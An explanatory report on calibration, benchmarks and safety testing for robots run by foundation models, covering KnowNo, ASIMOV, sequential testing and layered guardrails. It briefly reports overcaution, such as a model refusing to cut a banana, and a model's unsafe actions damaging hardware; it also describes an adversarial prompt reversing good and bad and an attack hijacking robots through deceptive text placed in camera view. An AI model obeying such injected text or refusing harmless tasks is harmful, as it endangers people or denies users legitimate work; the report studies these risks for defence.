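Newer models that reason at length may not solve the problem, because KnowNo needs token probabilities. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that the leading closed reasoning models generally didn't reveal them. The alternative is to ask a model how confident it is, which Mei and colleagues tried with four models from late 2024 and early 2025.

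The models were usually overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on some benchmarks. But on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning made them more confident. From low to high effort, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on these questions grew by seven percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by two for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

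Mei and colleagues then gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and had it look for flaws. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated but Claude 3.7 Sonnet worse, so a developer can't assume that self-criticism will help a particular model.

Conformal prediction could also calibrate these stated confidences, since its guarantee holds for any kind of score. But if a model's stated confidence is about 90% for right and wrong answers alike, no threshold can separate them, and the robot will have to ask for help on almost every decision.

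### What the robot sees

KnowNo also assumes that the LLM receives a complete and correct description of the objects in the scene. If the camera system misses the metal bowl or labels it as plastic, the guarantee no longer applies.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, used conformal prediction to correct an existing perception program that draws boxes around obstacles. For each of about 400 environments where they knew the obstacles' true positions, they calculated how much the boxes would have to grow to cover every obstacle. Conformal prediction then gave an enlargement large enough for a chosen share of new environments.

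Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route, and therefore what it sees, so data from the old route may not represent the new one. Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the enlargement needed in the worst case over a fixed set of viewpoints that any planner could use, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the route.

In the hardware test, a four-legged robot crossed a room full of chairs with a safety target of 85%. The method expanded the boxes by 0.73 meters on each side, but the blocked area shrinks quickly as the robot moves, because it treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied. The robot was safe in 90% of 30 room layouts. A version calibrated on the average viewpoint expanded the boxes by only 0.02 meters, and the robot hit a chair in half of its trials.

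This only partly addresses KnowNo's problem, because it covers the locations of static obstacles but doesn't identify the objects. A planner choosing between bowls must be able to identify the metal one.

#### Looking around first

Sometimes the robot needs to see more of the scene rather than ask a person. Majumdar's lab studied this case with researchers at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute. In *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a robot enters an unfamiliar building and has to answer a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, scores the possible answers from each new view. The robot rules out answers as it goes and stops when one is left.

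A view of the hallway says nothing about the dishwasher, so it shouldn't rule anything out. The score for an answer is therefore

relevance × (confidence in the answer − 1)

Relevance is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the view is enough to answer the question. If relevance is 0, every answer scores 0, the highest possible score, and all of them stay in the set. If relevance is 1, an answer the model has little confidence in scores close to −1 and drops out. As in KnowNo's multi-step version, calibration uses the lowest score over the whole search.

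The researchers used 300 simulated scenarios for calibration and 200 for testing. The robot reached the same success rate in fewer steps than with uncalibrated stopping rules. But if time runs out while several answers remain, the robot gives its best guess from the most relevant view, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to that guess. Even with the longest search, the robot answered only about 60% of the questions correctly, mostly because the vision-language model misread views that showed the answer. The researchers couldn't use the stronger GPT-4V because it didn't provide the probabilities they needed.

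### Carrying out the plan

The 11-point gap in the kitchen came from KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever the planner chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, samples several possible motions from the robot's policy and predicts the result of each with a learned simulator. A vision-language model describes these results in words and scores them against the instruction, along with a "none of the above" option.

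Conformal prediction again produces a set of options. If the set contains one motion, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks a person to take over and show it the correct motion, and the system later trains on that demonstration. This improves on KnowNo, because clarifying an instruction doesn't help a robot that can't insert the block in either hole. But if the simulator wrongly predicts a successful insertion, the robot may still confidently choose a motion that fails.

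Many newer robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions directly into motion, with no separate planner that could list options. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight VLAs impossible instructions, such as picking up an object that wasn't there. The models completed the original task less often, but even when they failed they often kept reaching for the original target, so a failed task doesn't show that a robot noticed the problem. Adding an instruction to check for false premises didn't consistently help, so builders probably can't get KnowNo's behavior from these robots with a prompt alone.

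### Familiar tasks and reliable people

Like the PAC-Bayes bounds, KnowNo's guarantee doesn't hold under a distribution shift. Ren and colleagues could rule one out in their experiments because they defined the distributions themselves. For real homes, they suggest that the robot collect examples with its owner, who would tell it what each instruction meant. Labeling 400 examples took them about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. This seems feasible for an office kitchen, but less so for every household that buys a robot, and the examples would go out of date if the family moved or had a baby. Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned planner handled unfamiliar tasks well on hardware, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

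The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly every time. If the robot asks on 67% of tasks, as in the kitchen, and people answer 5% of its questions wrongly, their mistakes would cause at most about 3% of all tasks to fail, so a guarantee of 85% would fall to about 82%. The drop could be larger if people stopped paying attention, which seems likely with a robot that asks in nine trials out of ten. Ren and colleagues proposed including a model of human error in the calibration.

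Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee holds only on average across tasks. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks are simple and its prediction sets contain the right option for 95% of them, while for the other 20% they contain it only 45% of the time. The average is 85%, but the robot is unreliable at the harder tasks, which may be the dangerous ones.

The average also combines the tasks on which the robot asks for help with those on which it acts alone, so users can't take an 85% target to mean that the robot is right 85% of the time when it doesn't ask for help. In tests by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo met that target almost exactly, but when the robot was certain enough to act alone, it was wrong about 35% of the time. With introspective planning, it was wrong about 22% of the time.

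Engineers can calibrate each kind of task separately, so that the guarantee holds for microwave tasks as well as soda tasks. For a target of 85% with 99% confidence, they would need at least 29 examples of each kind. But with so few examples, the threshold would be the lowest score the LLM gave to any correct answer, and the robot would ask many questions. A separate guarantee for actions the robot takes without asking is harder, because whether it asks depends on the threshold itself.

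## Testing and safe deployment of robots run by foundation models

A robot that accepts any instruction can do harm in more ways than its makers can list, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Princeton hosted a one-day symposium on robots run by foundation models in November 2024. According to Princeton University's *Princeton Symposium on Safe Deployment of Foundation Models in Robotics* (2024), the "black-box nature" of these models makes it hard to ensure the robots are safe.

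Majumdar works on this problem with colleagues at Google DeepMind, in teams of five to more than 200 people. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and three colleagues argue that robots should follow written rules that people can read and change. They don't propose one set of rules for every robot, because laws and customs differ, and they want people to review the rules before a robot uses them. They also warn that written rules alone are not enough, and that their own examples are not for "deployments requiring safety guarantees".

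### Turning accidents into test questions

Sermanet and colleagues use the term semantic safety for the common-sense limits on a robot's behavior that depend on what things are and mean. For example, a robot may point a spoon at someone, but not a knife. To test AI models on these limits, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains about 500,000 situations and three million instructions.

Staging dangerous scenes with real robots would put people at risk, so the researchers generated images of them. They started with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that takes images and text, suggested a dangerous change to each frame, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new scene, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, cutting off a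 table leg with the chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

Other questions come from injury reports by the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals. One report records only that a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron. Gemini used the 338,265 reports from 2023 to write fictional scenes set just before an accident, along with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is in a hurry, and the model being tested must judge whether the custodian should leave without putting out warning signs.

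Most of the benchmark is training data. The researchers used the validation set for scoring. It has 2,273 instructions, of which 1,140 have labels from human voters.

### Writing a robot's constitution

For each dangerous scene, Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the bad outcome, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program assembled a constitution by going through a long list of these rules and keeping only those that added something new and didn't conflict with the others.

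An LLM then looked for cases in which a rule would give the wrong result, and amended the rule to cover them. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot that took it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

Developers use a constitution by putting it at the start of a model's prompt and asking the model whether an instruction violates it. The alignment rate is the share of answers that match the human labels, and random guessing would score about 50%. Sermanet and colleagues also measured this rate with an adversarial prompt, which told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. Their best result, 84.3%, is the average of the rates with and without the adversarial prompt.

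| Constitution (all with Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

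Under normal conditions, the best constitution improved on having none by only four percentage points, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. Most of the average improvement comes from the adversarial condition, where the comparison isn't quite fair. Without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, which is the judgment it was prompted to reverse.

The winning constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, which weakens the argument that people can read and correct it. A 32-rule alternative with about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%. The winner's score of 84.3% is probably a little too high, because it was the highest among 339 constitutions on the same questions.

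### From text to video and action

Majumdar also co-authored *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. It has 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that each come with a physical limit the robot must respect, such as a maximum weight. The team tested the leading models of September 2025.

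GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of text scenarios on average. They did worse at judging proposed actions, with best scores of 74% for an action's effect on the risk and 66% for how severe an injury could still be afterwards. Accuracy was also lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

The models did worst on the images. In one, they had to choose where a simple clamp should grip an object so that the object wouldn't rotate out of it, and all three models chose badly. Across the models tested, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the stated limit. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples in which it listed every object and checked each against the limit. It broke the limits less often than any other model.

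These scores are percentages, like Majumdar's guarantees, but they don't bound how often a robot will fail. A statistical guarantee needs samples from the situations the robot will work in, but AI models generated the ASIMOV scenes, and the researchers rebalanced the injury reports for variety. Sermanet and colleagues' alignment rate also counts a needless refusal the same as a fatal mistake. In a live demonstration, their model flagged cutting a banana as a problem and gave the banana's fragility as the reason.

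Answering a question about safety is also easier than acting safely. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes AI agents that reliably approved valid actions when given all the evidence, but succeeded far less often when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. It also describes a case in which researchers let a leading model control a robot's hand directly and had to stop the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

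### How many trials are enough?

Engineers have to run a robot to measure what it does. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, ten times as many as showing 99%. At five minutes each, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, and engineers have to test each new version of the policy again.

Researchers who test robot arms often manage only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). Even 60 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

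The result also depends on what counts as success. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that a robot can complete its task while pressing too hard or knocking into other objects.

#### Stopping a test early

Snyder and colleagues, including Majumdar, tried to learn more from each trial when comparing two policies. Engineers want to stop testing as soon as the new policy is clearly ahead. But if they apply an ordinary statistical test after every trial, they will declare too many false winners, because each test is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. They usually avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance, which wastes time when one policy is much better.

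Their method, N-SCORE, allows a check after every pair of trials. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. Each policy attempts the task and receives a score r between 0 and 1, and then

new X = X × [1 + ξ × (r of new policy − r of old policy)]

Before seeing each result, the program chooses ξ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the result counts. The test ends in favor of the new policy if X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false positives. For a rate of 5%, X has to reach 20.

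X is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the new policy. If the new policy is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavorable, and Ville's inequality limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 to at most one in 20, however many bets there are. If ξ stays at 0.5 and the new policy succeeds eight times in a row while the old one fails, X reaches 25.6 and the test ends.

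N-SCORE also accepts partial credit, such as for completing four of six steps. Snyder and colleagues applied it to data from an earlier study that compared a pretrained policy with policies trained from scratch on five simulated and five real tasks. STEP, an earlier test that also stops early, accepts only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues also adapted WSR, an existing statistical method, for comparison.

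| Trials needed | Fixed number | STEP | N-SCORE, partial credit | WSR, partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 | 604 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 | 260 |

On these tasks, N-SCORE did about as well as WSR, so the savings came from stopping early and giving partial credit. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in a comparison of four policies with continuous scores, where it needed 1,419 trials and WSR needed 1,881.

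The limit on false positives holds only if the trials are i.i.d. samples, so engineers can't rearrange the table to suit one policy. A winning policy may still be unsafe, because the test shows only that it is better than the other.

#### Testing in generated video

Some tests are too dangerous to run on real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues ran such tests inside Veo, Google's video-generating model. Majumdar was one of the paper's 22 authors.

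They trained Veo on robot data to generate what the robot's four cameras would show next from the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, Veo generates the result, and this continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or failure.

The researchers compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded.

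They also edited the starting images to add colored backgrounds, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and built matching real scenes. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

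The researchers tested safety by generating scenes in which a hazard was not obvious from the instruction alone. In one scene, the policy touched a person's hand when instructed to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes.

These tests can find dangerous behavior but can't show that none is left. Veo has trouble with small objects and contact, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, note that a policy looks better than it is if a generated video shows success where the real robot would have failed. After surveying about 150 ways to check robot behavior, they concluded that engineers learn less about the task from a high score when the check takes fewer resources, happens earlier or runs more often.

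Majumdar, Apurva Badithela and others have also studied how a few real trials can correct the estimate from an imperfect simulator. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. Engineers pick 50 of the scenes at random and build them for real. The robot succeeds in 40, including all 36 where it had succeeded in simulation. The simulated success rate on these scenes was therefore eight points too low (72% rather than 80%), so the engineers raise the overall estimate from 70% to 78%. The margin of error is about eight points, compared with 11 for the real trials alone. If simulated and real results often disagreed, though, the corrected estimate could be less precise than one based only on the real trials.

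### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. It includes a VLA that can control a whole humanoid robot and a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that directs the VLA and talks to people. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) lists Majumdar as one of more than 200 team members.

The release introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how safely a planner directs a VLA. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and, as KnowNo does, asks a person for help when it is unsure. Parada doesn't credit the benchmark to particular researchers or give scores for it, and refers readers to a separate safety report.

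In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. They also report that it outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. But it was only 57.4% accurate at identifying which of five stages of a task a moment in a video showed, so it may not always detect that a job has gone wrong.

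ER 1.6 abstained on only 16.5% of the 6,069 instructions in the *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark*. Better prompting raised this to 93.6%, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model would refuse harmless requests. Prompting didn't consistently help the VLAs that Hou and colleagues tested, so the planner may be a better place to check whether the robot should decline an instruction.

### Several layers of protection

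Many developers add guardrails, separate programs that block unsafe actions while the robot is running. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that existing guardrails stop the task instead of making it safe, and that they miss dangers that arise during a harmless task.

*EMBGuard* (2026) gives the example of a robot told to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it. The instruction itself is harmless, so a filter that checks only instructions would let it through. A guardrail that checks each step against the current scene can flag wiping the sink as an electrical risk and suggest moving the blender first, so that the robot can still finish the job.

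Sermanet and colleagues tested a second check on seven driving situations in which attackers had already tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. The checking model caught all seven with some constitutions, and also without a constitution when its prompt included instructions to reason first and a warning about manipulation. This supports having a second check, but with only seven cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 65%.

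Google DeepMind also layers semantic, physical and operational safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a hazard has to pass through all of them to cause an accident. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one such safeguard, in which the models reason explicitly about possible safety violations.

Safety layers that rely on the same cameras or the same model may fail together. Three layers that each missed 10% of hazards would together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures were independent. But if a misleading image fooled all three in 5% of cases, they would miss at least 5%, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would miss those hazards too. Attackers can cause such failures deliberately. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack that takes control of robots by placing deceptive text where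 their cameras will see it. Engineers therefore need to test the layers together, and preferably include one that works differently, such as a sensor that cuts the power when someone comes close.

Google DeepMind doesn't present its own safety layers as a guarantee. It said its 2025 models' ability to stop when a person approaches was ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for its new planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation.
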